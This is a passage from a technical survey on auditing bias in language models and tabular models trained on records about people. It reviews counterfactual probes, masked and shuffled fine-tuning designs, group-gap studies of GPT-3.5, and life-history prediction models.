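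An auditor without a causal model could ask a language model to rewrite the record. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, compared this approach with changing only the recorded race. They tested TabPFN v2, which is a transformer built for tables, not a language model. The study involved no fine-tuning because TabPFN had already been trained on artificial datasets and received labelled rows as context.

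Anderson and colleagues had Llama 3 8B rewrite records from two datasets as if the person's race were different. They instructed the model to avoid stereotypes and change only what race could plausibly affect. One dataset, UTICalc, has seven yes-or-no features of children who may have a urinary tract infection, and the other, COMPAS, has six features of 6,172 defendants. The researchers then discarded rewritten records that broke cause-and-effect links estimated from the data, which left 271 of 398 for UTICalc and 2,853 of 3,696 for COMPAS.

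Anderson and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect of race by activation steering, which changes a network's internal activity while it makes a prediction. They used the difference between the activity for an original record and for its altered version as a direction associated with race, and added a multiple of it at one layer of the network, without retraining. Before steering, accuracy on the training data was 75.5% for UTICalc and 74.8% for COMPAS.

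The table gives the changes after steering, in percentage points. The effect of race is the average size of the change in predicted probability between the original and altered records. An asterisk means the 95% interval includes zero.

| Source of the steering direction | Tested on | Effect of race | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTICalc, simple flips | UTICalc | −15.4 | −5.5 |
| UTICalc, simple flips | COMPAS | −8.9 | −4.3 |
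| COMPAS, simple flips | UTICalc | −12.5 | −1.0* |
| COMPAS, simple flips | COMPAS | +16.5 | −2.5* |
| UTICalc, rewritten records | UTICalc | −2.1 | 0 |
| UTICalc, rewritten records | COMPAS | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| COMPAS, rewritten records | UTICalc | −8.8 | 0 |
| COMPAS, rewritten records | COMPAS | −4.6 | −0.6* |

Steering reduced the effect of race in seven of the eight tests. Simple flips usually reduced it more but also lowered accuracy more, and in one test they made the effect much larger. Anderson and colleagues suspect that part of the direction learned from simple flips reflects how unrealistic the altered records are, not race. They add that the two sets of records also differ in size and filtering, which confounds the comparison.

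They also suggest that the layer they steered holds a representation of race that the network uses for different tasks. The evidence for this is weak. Disabling that layer reduced the effect of race by only 1.6%. Steering with a random direction of the same strength might also have pushed predictions closer together, but the study reports no test of this.

Rewritten records also have a drawback for auditing word associations. Llama's own associations determine which features change along with race, so the auditor would be using one language model's prior to measure another's.

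### Matching real people

Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, compare each borrower with a real person from the other group rather than an invented record. They divide the training data by group and by outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid. For a woman who repaid, they look for the man who repaid and is closest to her in income, credit score, debts and other financial features. If no man is close enough, she stays unmatched.

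Every matched man is plausible because he is a real person. But he may differ from the woman in occupation, address and anything else outside the financial features, so a difference between their predictions isn't necessarily due to sex, and Popoola and Sheppard don't claim that their matches are true counterfactuals. They use the matches mainly to check whether a model gives similar weight to the same financial features in both records, since a lender could approve two people for different reasons.

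Matching also depends on judgements about which features are legitimate. Popoola and Sheppard exclude postcodes, for example, because historical segregation ties them to race.

### Can sex or race vary on its own?

All of these probes assume that an auditor can change a person's sex or race and hold at least something else constant. Some philosophers and legal scholars reject that assumption. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) argues that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If being treated as a wife is part of what it means to be a woman in a given society, "sex with everything else the same" doesn't describe anything real. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* argues that the problem would remain even if there were a practical way to change a person's race.

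Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, add that whether a counterfactual is true depends on which imagined worlds we count as similar enough to the real one. For instance, someone has to decide whether a woman's male counterpart has her job or the job that a man with her talents would probably have had. They regard this choice as a value judgement that auditors should state openly.

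Kusner and colleagues reply that a change of race can be shorthand for many smaller changes, which may each be possible even if they are not all possible together. For example, researchers already randomise the names on job applications to change how employers perceive an applicant's race. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) similarly argues that a test can manipulate a signal of race instead of race itself, and that this is compatible with the view that race is a social construct. What counts as a signal of race still depends on social facts and moral judgements.

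The replies work well for serialized records, where the word "female" is a signal that an auditor can change. Changing only that word measures how a model reacts to it, regardless of how sex is defined. The objection applies to the further claim that this reaction measures discrimination against women, because "wife", an occupation or a career break may also signal sex.

### Why a reaction doesn't reveal its source

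Even a perfect probe shows only that a model's predictions depend on an attribute, not why. Changing "female" to "male" raised the wife's predicted chances from 50% to 67% in the regression on real incomes, which learned only from the census records. TabPFN's predictions also depended on race, although it had learned no associations from text.

When one attribute is changed, a fine-tuned language model's prediction can change because of the records it was trained on, its prior, or both. If the prior favours husbands and the training records favour wives, the two can cancel out, so the prediction doesn't change even though the words affect it. To separate the two sources, an auditor has to change the training as well as the person's record.

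### Fine-tuning with and without the words

One design fine-tunes two sets of models on the same people and outcomes. One set gets the real words, and the other gets neutral codes for both names and values, so that "The sex is female" becomes, say, "The feature_003 is value_1". The auditor then flips the same attribute in both:

contribution of the words = flip effect with real words − flip effect with masked words

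Masking only the feature names would leave the word "female" in place. The masked version also has to meet the earlier requirements, such as keeping the layout of the original records.

The auditor has to choose how much to mask. If only the sex column gets codes, the value "wife" in another column still reveals the sex of many people. If every column gets codes, the model also can't use what it learned about education and occupation, and it may rely more on sex. Running both versions would show whether the choice affects the results.

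The result can also mislead if the masked models haven't learned everything in the records. With few training examples, a prior could help a model learn a real pattern sooner, so the difference between the two sets would partly reflect faster learning. One way to check is to fit an ordinary regression to the same records and see whether its flip effect is about the same size as the masked models'.

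### Shuffling the attribute before training

The other design removes the training signal but leaves the words in place. Before fine-tuning, the auditor randomly shuffles the entries for sex among people. Everyone keeps their occupation, salary and outcome label, and the number of "female" entries stays the same. Value permutation, by contrast, keeps the two groups distinct.

After shuffling, "female" has no real link to the outcome. Any one shuffle can still create a link by chance, so the auditor repeats the shuffling and fine-tuning several times. These links go in both directions and tend to average out. If flipping the word still moves predictions in a consistent direction, the cause must be the prior.

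This design measures whether a prior persists after training on records in which the attribute is uninformative. This differs slightly from the prior's contribution to the model in use, because training on the shuffled records pushes the effect towards zero. If words such as "wife" stay in their original records, the model can still learn real differences between men and women from them, and the test covers only the word in the shuffled column. Replacing "husband" and "wife" with "spouse" avoids contradictory training records but changes what the model normally receives.

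### A worked example

Suppose that a company fine-tunes a model on the records of 2,000 employees, half of them women, to predict who will leave. About 15% leave. An auditor trains five models for each version of the records, each with a different random seed, the number that determines the order of the training records and other random choices. The auditor then changes "male" to "female" in a set of test records. These are the average changes in the predicted chance of leaving, in percentage points (all invented):

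| Training records | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 6.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Masked names and values | 2.2 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Sex shuffled | 3.4 | −0.2 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The meaning of the words contributes 5.8 − 2.9 = 2.9 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 4.2. If an ordinary regression on the same records gives an effect of about 3 points, the masked models have learned what the records contain, and roughly half of the original effect comes from the records and half from the meaning of the words.

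The runs with real and masked words differ by 0.9 points in the second pair and 5.4 points in the fourth, so a conclusion based on a single pair could have depended heavily on which pair was used.

The shuffled runs vary more because each shuffle leaves a chance difference between the groups. With 1,000 people in each group and 15% leaving, its typical size is

√(0.15 × 0.85 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.016

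or 1.6 percentage points. The average of 2.1 has a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 4.1, so these five runs only just indicate that some of the prior survived. Ten or twenty shuffles would give a firmer answer.

Results also vary between runs in practice. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2024) describes how language models fine-tuned with different seeds on tables can perform equally well overall but make conflicting predictions for the same person. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studies cognitive biases using three seeds per model, and notes that little research has examined how randomness in training affects bias.

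### The closest published experiments

No published study appears to have used either design on a language model fine-tuned on records about people. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came close in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, where they fine-tuned language models on Adult, COMPAS and credit data, in some cases after altering the training data to reduce bias. But they measured gaps between groups, which can't separate the effect of the prior from that of the records. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) changed demographic words in texts before fine-tuning and found less bias afterwards, but they aimed to reduce the bias rather than find its source.

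The closest experiments on language models used free text. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. They compared the ordinary model with copies that started from random weights and so had learned nothing from pretraining. Both kinds of model had similar gaps in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, with a correlation of 0.93 across occupations. The training biographies alone were therefore enough to produce most of the pattern.

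Steed and colleagues got a different result on a second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia. They removed every training comment that mentioned certain identity terms, such as "gay". The ordinary model still wrongly flagged comments with much the same terms as before, with a correlation of 0.93. For the models with random starting weights, the correlation was 0.09. As with shuffling, the training data no longer linked the words to the outcome, so the remaining bias must have depended on pretraining. But a pretrained association survives more easily when the words are absent than when they are shuffled, because nothing in the training data contradicts it.

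Experiments on image classifiers come closer to shuffling. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) pretrained networks on photos in which a yellow square appeared on some of the dogs and on no other category. They then fine-tuned the networks on new images with the square spread evenly across all categories. The square still affected predictions when they retrained only the last layer, but not when they retrained the whole network.

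A prior may also persist after fine-tuning for some attributes and not others. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) compared a network pretrained to have a strong gender bias with less biased networks after fine-tuning them all identically on photos of faces. The biased pretraining made a difference for 4 of 11 attributes, including earrings and blond hair.

The difference that Salman and colleagues found between partial and full retraining may also hold for language models such as T0, which researchers fine-tuned by training a small set of added weights. An auditor who shuffles an attribute should therefore use the same fine-tuning method that was used on the model under review.

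## Group gaps before and after fine-tuning

Most fairness studies of language models compare groups, for example by checking how much more often men than women get a favourable prediction. They don't alter individual records or retrain the model on shuffled ones. If a conventional model trained on the same records has a smaller gap, researchers often attribute the difference to what the language model learned in pretraining. The 2023 study of GPT-3.5 by Liu and colleagues is the main example for records about people, and its tables support only some of its conclusions.

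### GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues wrote records from Adult, German Credit and COMPAS as lists with lines such as "sex: Female". They compared GPT-3.5 with a random forest (100 decision trees that vote) and a small neural network with three hidden layers, both trained on the same datasets. In the Adult results below, each gap is the figure for women minus the figure for men, so a negative number means women did worse.

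| Model | Statistical parity gap | Equality of opportunity gap | Accuracy, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | −0.399 | −0.483 | 89.8% / 74.2% |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples in the prompt | −0.257 | −0.271 | 89.9% / 78.1% |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples with flipped outcome labels | −0.148 | +0.037 | 68.2% / 61.4% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | −0.190 | −0.137 | 91.5% / 79.9% |
| Random forest | −0.195 | −0.195 | 91.4% / 82.2% |
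| Neural network | −0.169 | −0.123 | 91.7% / 81.9% |

To judge these gaps, it helps to know how many women and men in the test set really earned more than $50,000. The published figures are enough to work this out:

share of high earners = (accuracy + share predicted high − 1) / (2 × share of high earners recognised − 1)

From the zero-shot figures, the share of men whose true label is positive is (0.742 + 0.464 − 1) / (2 × 0.840 − 1), or about 30%. The same calculation gives about 13% for women. A perfectly accurate model would therefore have a statistical parity gap of about −0.17.

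GPT-3.5's zero-shot predictions more than doubled that gap. It predicted a high income for 46% of men and 6.5% of women, and correctly identified 84% of the high-earning men but only 36% of the high-earning women. The researchers had given it no labelled records, so this exaggeration must come from its earlier training. Recalling any rows it may have memorised from the Adult dataset should have moved its predictions towards the real gap.

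When Liu and colleagues removed sex from the Adult records, the equality of opportunity gap fell from 0.483 to 0.273. When they removed race from the COMPAS records, the gap fell from 0.334 to 0.157. GPT-3.5 was clearly reacting to the words for sex and race. But the Adult records still contained words such as "Wife", so the model still had some information about sex when the gap was 0.273.

### What flipping the outcome labels shows

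The equality of opportunity gap on Adult almost disappeared when the outcome labels in the prompt's examples were flipped. Liu and colleagues take this as further evidence that the bias comes from pretraining. But flipped examples would also reduce a gap that the model had learned from correctly labeled examples, so the reduction alone doesn't show where the gap came from.

The model did not become fairer in any useful sense either. It predicted a high income for 40% of women, up from 8% with correct examples, although only 13% of women had a high income. It identified more of the high-earning women because it labelled so many women as high earners. Accuracy fell by 22 percentage points for women and 17 for men.

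The statistical parity gap is better evidence of a prior. In the flipped examples, roughly 87% of women and 70% of men appeared as high earners, so a model that followed the examples alone should have favoured women. GPT-3.5 still predicted high incomes more often for men than for women, by 15 percentage points. Its prior must have counteracted the examples, though that prior could have been about something more common in men's records, such as long working hours, as well as about sex itself.

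Flipping also didn't reduce the gaps on every dataset, contrary to the paper's claim. On German Credit, the equality of opportunity gap grew from 0.003 with correct examples to 0.170 with flipped ones.

### Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and the conventional models

The paper gives two different accounts of fine-tuning. According to its abstract, the gaps remain larger than those of conventional models. According to its section on fine-tuning, they are comparable and sometimes significantly better. The full results are mixed:

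| Dataset and measure | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, statistical parity | −0.190 | −0.195 | −0.169 |
| Adult, equality of opportunity | −0.137 | −0.195 | −0.123 |
| German Credit, statistical parity | +0.087 | −0.078 | −0.065 |
| German Credit, equality of opportunity | +0.141 | −0.062 | −0.064 |
| COMPAS, statistical parity | −0.193 | −0.271 | −0.280 |
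| COMPAS, equality of opportunity | −0.148 | −0.199 | −0.201 |

(The COMPAS figures compare black defendants with everyone else, and the favourable prediction is that a defendant won't reoffend.)

In absolute value, the gap was smaller after fine-tuning in six of the twelve possible comparisons and larger in the other six. Gaps were smaller on COMPAS, larger on German Credit and about the same on Adult. Neither the abstract nor the section on fine-tuning is right about all three datasets.

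The section on fine-tuning also gives the fine-tuned model's equality of opportunity gap on Adult as 0.071, well below the neural network's 0.123. The results table gives 0.137 for the same model, with a standard deviation of 0.098 across runs, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The published rates suggest that the test set had only 42 high-earning women. If so, 0.071 and 0.137 differ by about three women, and 0.137 and 0.123 by less than one.

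German Credit is even less informative. Its rates are consistent with a test set containing only 19 women who were good credit risks, so a gap of 0.141 would be fewer than three women. No model did much better than guessing, and the dataset's sex column is miscoded.

On COMPAS, the fine-tuned model had smaller gaps but was less accurate. It was right about 61% of the time, compared with 66–67% for the two conventional models and 66% for GPT-3.5 zero-shot. Fine-tuning could have shrunk the gaps by making the predictions noisier, without removing any association with race.

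Fine-tuning appears to have removed most of the exaggeration of group gaps in GPT-3.5's zero-shot predictions on Adult and COMPAS. After fine-tuning, its gaps were in the same range as those of models that had never learned from text. The study covers one model and one prompt format per dataset, and GPT-3.5 is now old.

### What a conventional model can tell an auditor

A conventional model trained on the same records shows roughly how large a gap those records can produce without any associations from text. If a language model's gap is far larger, as GPT-3.5's zero-shot gap was, those associations are a likely cause. Smaller differences are hard to interpret because conventional models also differ from one another. On Adult, the equality of opportunity gaps for the random forest and the neural network differed by 0.07.

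Conventional models can also exaggerate a gap. The earlier formula implies that about 49% of the black defendants in COMPAS and 61% of the others did not reoffend, a real gap of −0.12. Both conventional models had statistical parity gaps more than twice as large. One reason is that they turn probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. Suppose everyone in one group has a 55% chance of not reoffending, and everyone in another has a 45% chance. A model that always picks the likelier outcome gives everyone in the first group the favourable prediction and nobody in the second, so a real gap of 10 points becomes a predicted gap of 100. Another possible reason is that the COMPAS records included the commercial tool's own risk rating, which any of the models could have learned to follow.

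An auditor should therefore compare average predicted probabilities as well as final predictions, and train more than one kind of conventional model. A copy of the language model that starts from random weights, or one fine-tuned on masked words, is a closer comparison because it has the same architecture.

Liu and colleagues also tried resampling the training records by repeating some from the smaller group or dropping some from the larger one. On Adult, repeating records raised fine-tuned GPT-3.5's equality of opportunity gap from 0.137 to 0.226, while dropping records raised it only to 0.143. On COMPAS, neither method changed the gap by more than 0.02. Results for the conventional models were also uneven. The neural network's gap on Adult fell to 0.102 when records were repeated but rose to 0.206 when they were dropped.

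Resampling didn't reliably help, which isn't surprising. Copying women's records at random adds women to the data but doesn't change the share of them with high incomes, so sex and income remain just as strongly linked. To weaken that link, an analyst would have to change the mix of outcomes within each group.

### Does pretrained bias survive fine-tuning?

Researchers disagree about whether results like these are reassuring. Steed and colleagues used the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that a model's biases from pretraining carry over into its predictions after fine-tuning. Their 2022 experiments on occupations and toxic comments mostly went against it, but Salman and colleagues found clear cases of transfer the same year.

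Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for three epochs on more than 400,000 online biographies. In one experiment, they used a standard debiasing method before fine-tuning to reduce the model's associations between pronouns and occupations. After fine-tuning, the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a man's biography as from a woman's, about the same ratio as without debiasing.

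They then used a regression to compare the influence of pretraining with that of the fine-tuning data. The outcome was the rate at which the model recognised women in an occupation, divided by the rate for men. A 10% increase in the share of an occupation's biographies that were about women corresponded to a 6.5% increase in this ratio. Weakening the pretrained association by as much as the debiasing method had for nurses corresponded to a change of only 0.5%. Pretraining had more influence for toxic comments than for occupations, but still less than the fine-tuning data.

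Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this work with BERT, a model with 110 million parameters, and reached similar conclusions. They also removed from the biographies the 75 words that BERT associated most closely with "he" or "she". This reduced the gap between men and women in every occupation, while balancing the number of men and women had little effect. Removing a word like "mother" takes away both a pattern in the training data and a cue for whatever BERT already associated with mothers, so the result doesn't identify the source of the gap.

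Salman and colleagues worked only with images, but the linear model they use to explain why bias persists could also describe records about people. Each training record changes a feature's weight in proportion to the prediction error times the feature's value, so the weight never changes if the feature is zero in every record. For example, if a company has no widowed employees, fine-tuning a linear model on its staff records would leave the weight for "widowed" unchanged. In a language model, training on other words could also affect "widowed" because they share weights, but the records would contain nothing to correct the model's association with that word.

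Their experiments fit this explanation. If a network had learned to associate a yellow square with dogs and the new training images contained no squares, the association survived even after the researchers retrained the whole network, but it was weaker than when they retrained only the last layer. How much of it survived did not clearly depend on how often the square had appeared in pretraining. Associations the researchers had not planted also transferred. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection with a category for tennis balls, reacted to yellow circles after fine-tuning on a dataset without that category, while networks trained only on the second dataset did not.

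Another experiment used photos of faces. The pretraining photos had too many older men and younger women, so the network learned to associate being male with being old. Salman and colleagues then fine-tuned it only on women, half of them old and half young. The fine-tuned network was still more likely to classify men as old.

Side by side, the two groups' findings mostly agree:

| Study | Attribute in the fine-tuning data | Influence of pretraining afterwards |
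|---|---|---|
| Steed and colleagues, biographies | Present and linked to the outcome | Small |
| Steed and colleagues, comments without identity terms | Absent | Large |
| Salman and colleagues, images without the square | Absent | Clear, but weaker after full retraining |
| Salman and colleagues, square spread evenly | Present but not linked to the outcome | Remains if only the last layer is retrained |
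| Salman and colleagues, balanced photos of men and women | Present but not linked to the outcome | Remains if only the last layer is retrained |

Pretraining has little visible influence when the fine-tuning data contain plenty of evidence about an attribute, and much more when they contain none. The difficult case for an employer or bank is in between, when the data include only a few relevant records, such as those of 25 divorced employees, rather than hundreds of thousands of biographies. None of these experiments measured how the influence of pretraining changes with the number of relevant records.

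The studies also measured different things. Steed and colleagues compared groups of real biographies, which can differ in many words. Salman and colleagues changed one thing in an image and checked whether the prediction changed, as in a counterfactual probe. Both results could be true of the same model, because it might have the group gap that its fine-tuning data would produce anyway while its predictions still change in response to a cue it learned in pretraining.

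Jin and Barbieri (2021) report in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that reducing bias in a model can still help after others fine-tune it for new tasks. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their own results because Jin and Barbieri's method uses an extra round of fine-tuning, and they found that fine-tuning can overwrite some earlier biases.

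### Tests on newer models

BERT and RoBERTa are much smaller than current models, and newer studies have mostly used prompting. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier work found little transfer partly because it measured bias differently before and after fine-tuning. They used the same measure throughout, on versions of Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to decide which of two workers a pronoun referred to, and the researchers recorded how much more often the models chose each occupation for "he" than for "she".

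The pattern of bias across occupations hardly changed when the researchers turned the sentences into explicit questions, with or without solved examples. The correlation was at least 0.94 for every model. But correlation doesn't measure the size of a bias, and in the largest Llama model the average difference between "he" and "she" fell from 22% to 10% with a zero-shot question. High correlations are also less surprising here than they would be after fine-tuning, because prompting doesn't change the weights.

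Sivakumar and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, which is general training to follow requests. Some of the bias disappeared, but for Mistral and Falcon the correlation across occupations was above 0.98. Instruction tuning doesn't normally teach a model how an attribute relates to a particular outcome, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that large task datasets can override a prior.

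In May 2026, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu published *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, which used the same tables as Liu and colleagues. They gave three Gemma models with 1 to 2 billion parameters up to eight examples in a prompt. Both groups in their test sets had the same share of favourable outcomes, so a perfect model would have no statistical parity gap. Auditors could copy this design to avoid mistaking a real difference in outcomes for a model's bias.

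Tenorio and colleagues found that the gaps depended heavily on how they chose the examples, so such gaps are a poor measure of the model's own bias. One of the three models was pretrained in a way that limits the influence of any single text. It showed weaker stereotypes when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to sentences, but it wasn't consistently fairer when it classified people. A prior measured from word probabilities may therefore not help much in predicting the group gap an auditor will find.

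Researchers still report unfair predictions from prompted models. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues tested ways to reduce group gaps through the prompt. In *Fair-CCD*, Liu, Sun and colleagues describe the improvements from earlier methods as highly unstable across models and tasks.

### What a group gap cannot show

A group gap can be small because a model gives almost everyone the same prediction. In the zero-shot setting, GPT-3.5 classed 98% of both women and men in German Credit as good risks. Its statistical parity gap was 0.004, the smallest in the study, but its accuracy was 47% for women and 56% for men. The near-zero gap doesn't show what the model associates with women and credit, since almost any association would be too weak to change its answer.

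A fine-tuned model's gap can also match the gap in the records without coming from them. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's statistical parity gap on Adult was −0.190, close to the real gap of −0.17, but part of it could have come from what remained of the model's prior.

The most misleading case is a prior that offsets a real difference. Suppose that women at a company have longer service than men and are therefore less likely to leave. A fine-tuned model learns this correctly, but it also has a prior that women leave their jobs more often. The average predictions might look like this (the numbers are invented):

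| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving, based on service and other features | 10% | 15% |
| Added because the record contains "female" | 5 points | 0 |
| Final prediction | 15% | 15% |

The model rates every woman as 5 percentage points more likely to leave than a man with the same service, pay and job. Changing "female" to "male" in a typical woman's record would lower her predicted chance of leaving from 15% to 10%. But the average predictions for women and men are equal, so an auditor who compared only group averages might approve the model.

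## Models trained on life histories, case records and staff files

Most of the studies so far used a few columns describing a person at one moment. Since 2024, researchers have also fine-tuned language models on fuller records, such as decades of people's jobs, marriages and illnesses, or case notes about homeless clients. They mainly wanted accurate predictions, and few checked whether those predictions came from the records or from what the model already associated with the words. One study compared real words with neutral codes, but only for job titles, not for sex or marital status.

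### A life as a list of events

In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral Small 3.1, an open model with 24 billion parameters, on household survey data from the German Socio-Economic Panel for 1984 to 2020. They included the 65,606 people with at least ten recorded life events and held out a fifth of them for testing. Each event is a line of text, such as a job start "at age 24 (1972)" with the occupation "Mechanical Engineers". The prompt also gives the person's gender and year of birth.

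The model learned 18 tasks together. They include predicting the rest of someone's life, putting shuffled events in order and spotting an event that belongs to somebody else. The main one is to predict a person's next event and their age when it happens:

| Model | Right event | Right event and age | Average error in years, if the event is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% | 1.15 |
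| XGBoost (a series of decision trees) | 58.2% | 15.0% | 1.78 |
| GRU (a neural network for sequences) | 56.5% | 13.8% | 2.23 |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% | 2.22 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 50.4% | 8.8% | 2.81 |

LifeSentence's lead is mostly in timing. XGBoost picked the right event almost as often, but when it did, it gave the right age only 26% of the time, compared with 57% for LifeSentence. Part of this difference may arise because XGBoost used a regression, which predicts an average. If half of a group have their next event after one year and the other half after seven, the regression predicts about four years and is wrong for everyone. LifeSentence writes out the number it assigns the highest probability, so it can be exactly right for half of them.

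Liu, Xi and colleagues credit much of Mistral's advantage to pretraining, since it already connects "apprenticeship" with "vocational certificate". Their comparison can't establish this, because Mistral received the details of each event, such as the occupation, degree or diagnosis, while the other models received only the event's type. The neural networks among them didn't get people's past incomes either. The paper also reports no results for Mistral before fine-tuning, which would have shown what it predicts from pretraining alone.

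The researchers hid some events from the model to see which ones mattered. Hiding a retirement or the end of a job hurt its predictions most. But hiding an event removes the fact along with the words, so it doesn't show whether the predictions depend on what the words mean.

### A pay gap with two possible sources

LifeSentence's predicted incomes follow well-known patterns. Men's incomes rise faster than women's over a career, and graduates' rise faster than non-graduates'. After the birth of a child, fathers' incomes keep rising, while mothers' drop sharply and recover slowly over the next decade, a pattern known as the motherhood penalty. Liu, Xi and colleagues emphasise that the model learned these patterns "without explicit supervision".

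However, the income task used real incomes as labels. Each training prompt gave a person's gender, year of birth and life events, and the correct answer contained their recorded incomes. The researchers use "without explicit supervision" to mean that nobody gave the model a rule such as "men earn more". An ordinary regression would also learn a gender gap from these records without being given such a rule.

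The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how much of the gender gap in the predictions reflects the data and how much reflects stereotypes from pretraining.

For the average man and woman, the predicted gap more likely comes from the training data. The training set has about 52,000 people, and in earlier experiments pretraining had little visible influence when the records contained plenty of evidence about an attribute. The predicted gap is also about the same size and shape as the real one, which limits how much a stereotype could be distorting the averages. Less common cases, such as stay-at-home fathers, are harder to judge. LifeSentence was trained with only one pass over its data, and Mistral's original weights were left unchanged. For the reasons given earlier, a prior about a small group could easily survive such training.

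The researchers did not test logistic regression or XGBoost on the income task because it needs a series of values. A conventional model would still be a useful comparison, and a regression that predicts one year's income at a time would be enough to show how large a gap the records alone can produce.

To separate the two sources, the researchers could fine-tune copies of Mistral with gender masked or shuffled, as described in the section on changing one attribute, and then switch the gender in parents' records while keeping the events the same. Mothers in the panel switch to part-time work more often than fathers do, and part-time work should lower anyone's predicted income. Part of the motherhood penalty may therefore come from the events rather than from how the model treats the word "female". The events also indicate people's gender. For example, Germany conscripted only men, so a record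 of military service usually belongs to a man even if gender is recorded as a code.

### Replacing job titles with codes

In *LABOR-LLM*, Athey, Brunborg and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind on job titles. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 to predict which of 335 occupations a person would have next, with unemployment and being out of the labour force included as categories. The training data were careers from three US government surveys, written out like résumés that also gave each person's gender, ethnicity, region and education.

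They measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely jobs a model is choosing between. Guessing at random gives 335, and lower is better. These are the results for the largest survey, which has 31,056 people:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, zero-shot | 361.7 |
| Llama 2, with a list of job titles and ten résumés in the prompt | 20.7 |
| Frequency of each job change in the training data | 14.6 |
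| CAREER, which receives jobs as codes | 8.6 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 8.4 |

(The second row comes from a version of Llama 2 that accepts longer prompts, tested on a tenth of the people.)

Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 was worse than random guessing at predicting people's next jobs, partly because it gave some probability to job titles that weren't on the list of possible jobs. Even when given a list and examples, it did worse than predictions based only on how often people move from one job to another.

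But pretrained knowledge of job titles still helped after fine-tuning. Athey and colleagues replaced each occupation with a random code, so that cashiers became "job_045", and fine-tuned another copy of Llama 2 on the same careers. Its predictions were much worse than those of the copy trained on real titles, even though each survey supplied more than 100,000 training observations. T0 lost nearly all the benefit of meaningful column names after 512 examples, but job titles are probably more like the numerous and often rare medical conditions in the insurance claims used with T0.

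CAREER, a much smaller model that isn't given job titles, performed almost as well as the fine-tuned Llama 2 after being pretrained on more than 20 million résumés. This suggests that enough other data can substitute for the words in job titles.

The test has two limitations as evidence about bias. Job titles were both the features and the answers, so their meaning could have helped the model interpret people's histories, choose the next job, or both. The résumés also kept the word for each person's gender. Athey and colleagues found that gender is important for predicting job changes, but they didn't test whether the model learned this from the surveys or already associated certain jobs with women.

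Some of the job titles also look wrong. "Postmasters and mail superintendents" make up 5.8% of the observations in the largest survey, the largest share of any occupation, and phlebotomists, who draw blood, are among the six most common entries. The United States has far fewer postmasters than that. Presumably a broad category, perhaps of managers, was given the title of one narrow job within it. As with the mistranslated codes in German Credit, a language model will apply whatever it associates with postmasters to everyone in the category.

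### Millions of Dutch records

The Book of Life project turns population records into text on a much larger scale. Dutch government agencies keep separate files on where people live, who they live with, their jobs and their education. Fitting these into one row per person loses a lot of detail, such as the order in which someone moved house, separated and remarried. In *The Book of Life approach*, Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) instead write each person's records out as a short biography. They chose text partly because they hope to draw on the extensive knowledge of social life that language models have already learned.

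Their software lets researchers choose which files to include, which other people to describe (a partner or housemates, for example) and how to word the result. They produced over 100 million of these "books" on 4 million people. Most of the books are around three pages long.

The software could also make it easy to test how the words affect predictions. By default, it copies the codes in the registry, so a man's record contains "gbageslacht: 1". An optional dictionary turns this into "Sex at birth: Male". Researchers could fine-tune one model on each version and compare them. They would first need to change some of the codes, because "geslacht" is Dutch for sex and 1 is a common code for male, so a language model might infer what they mean. Verhagen and colleagues describe the dictionary but don't report such a test.

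The project began as an entry in a competition to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Satish, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, fine-tuned an open language model on the books and named the result Cruijff. Cruijff was more accurate than a simple demographic benchmark, and it improved when the researchers added predictions from a conventional tree-based model to the text.

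*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the competition's results as F1 scores. These run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a model finds most of the births and makes few false predictions.

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Best tree-based model | 0.59 |
| Language model fine-tuned on text | 0.57 |
| Transformer trained on life events written in symbols | 0.57 |
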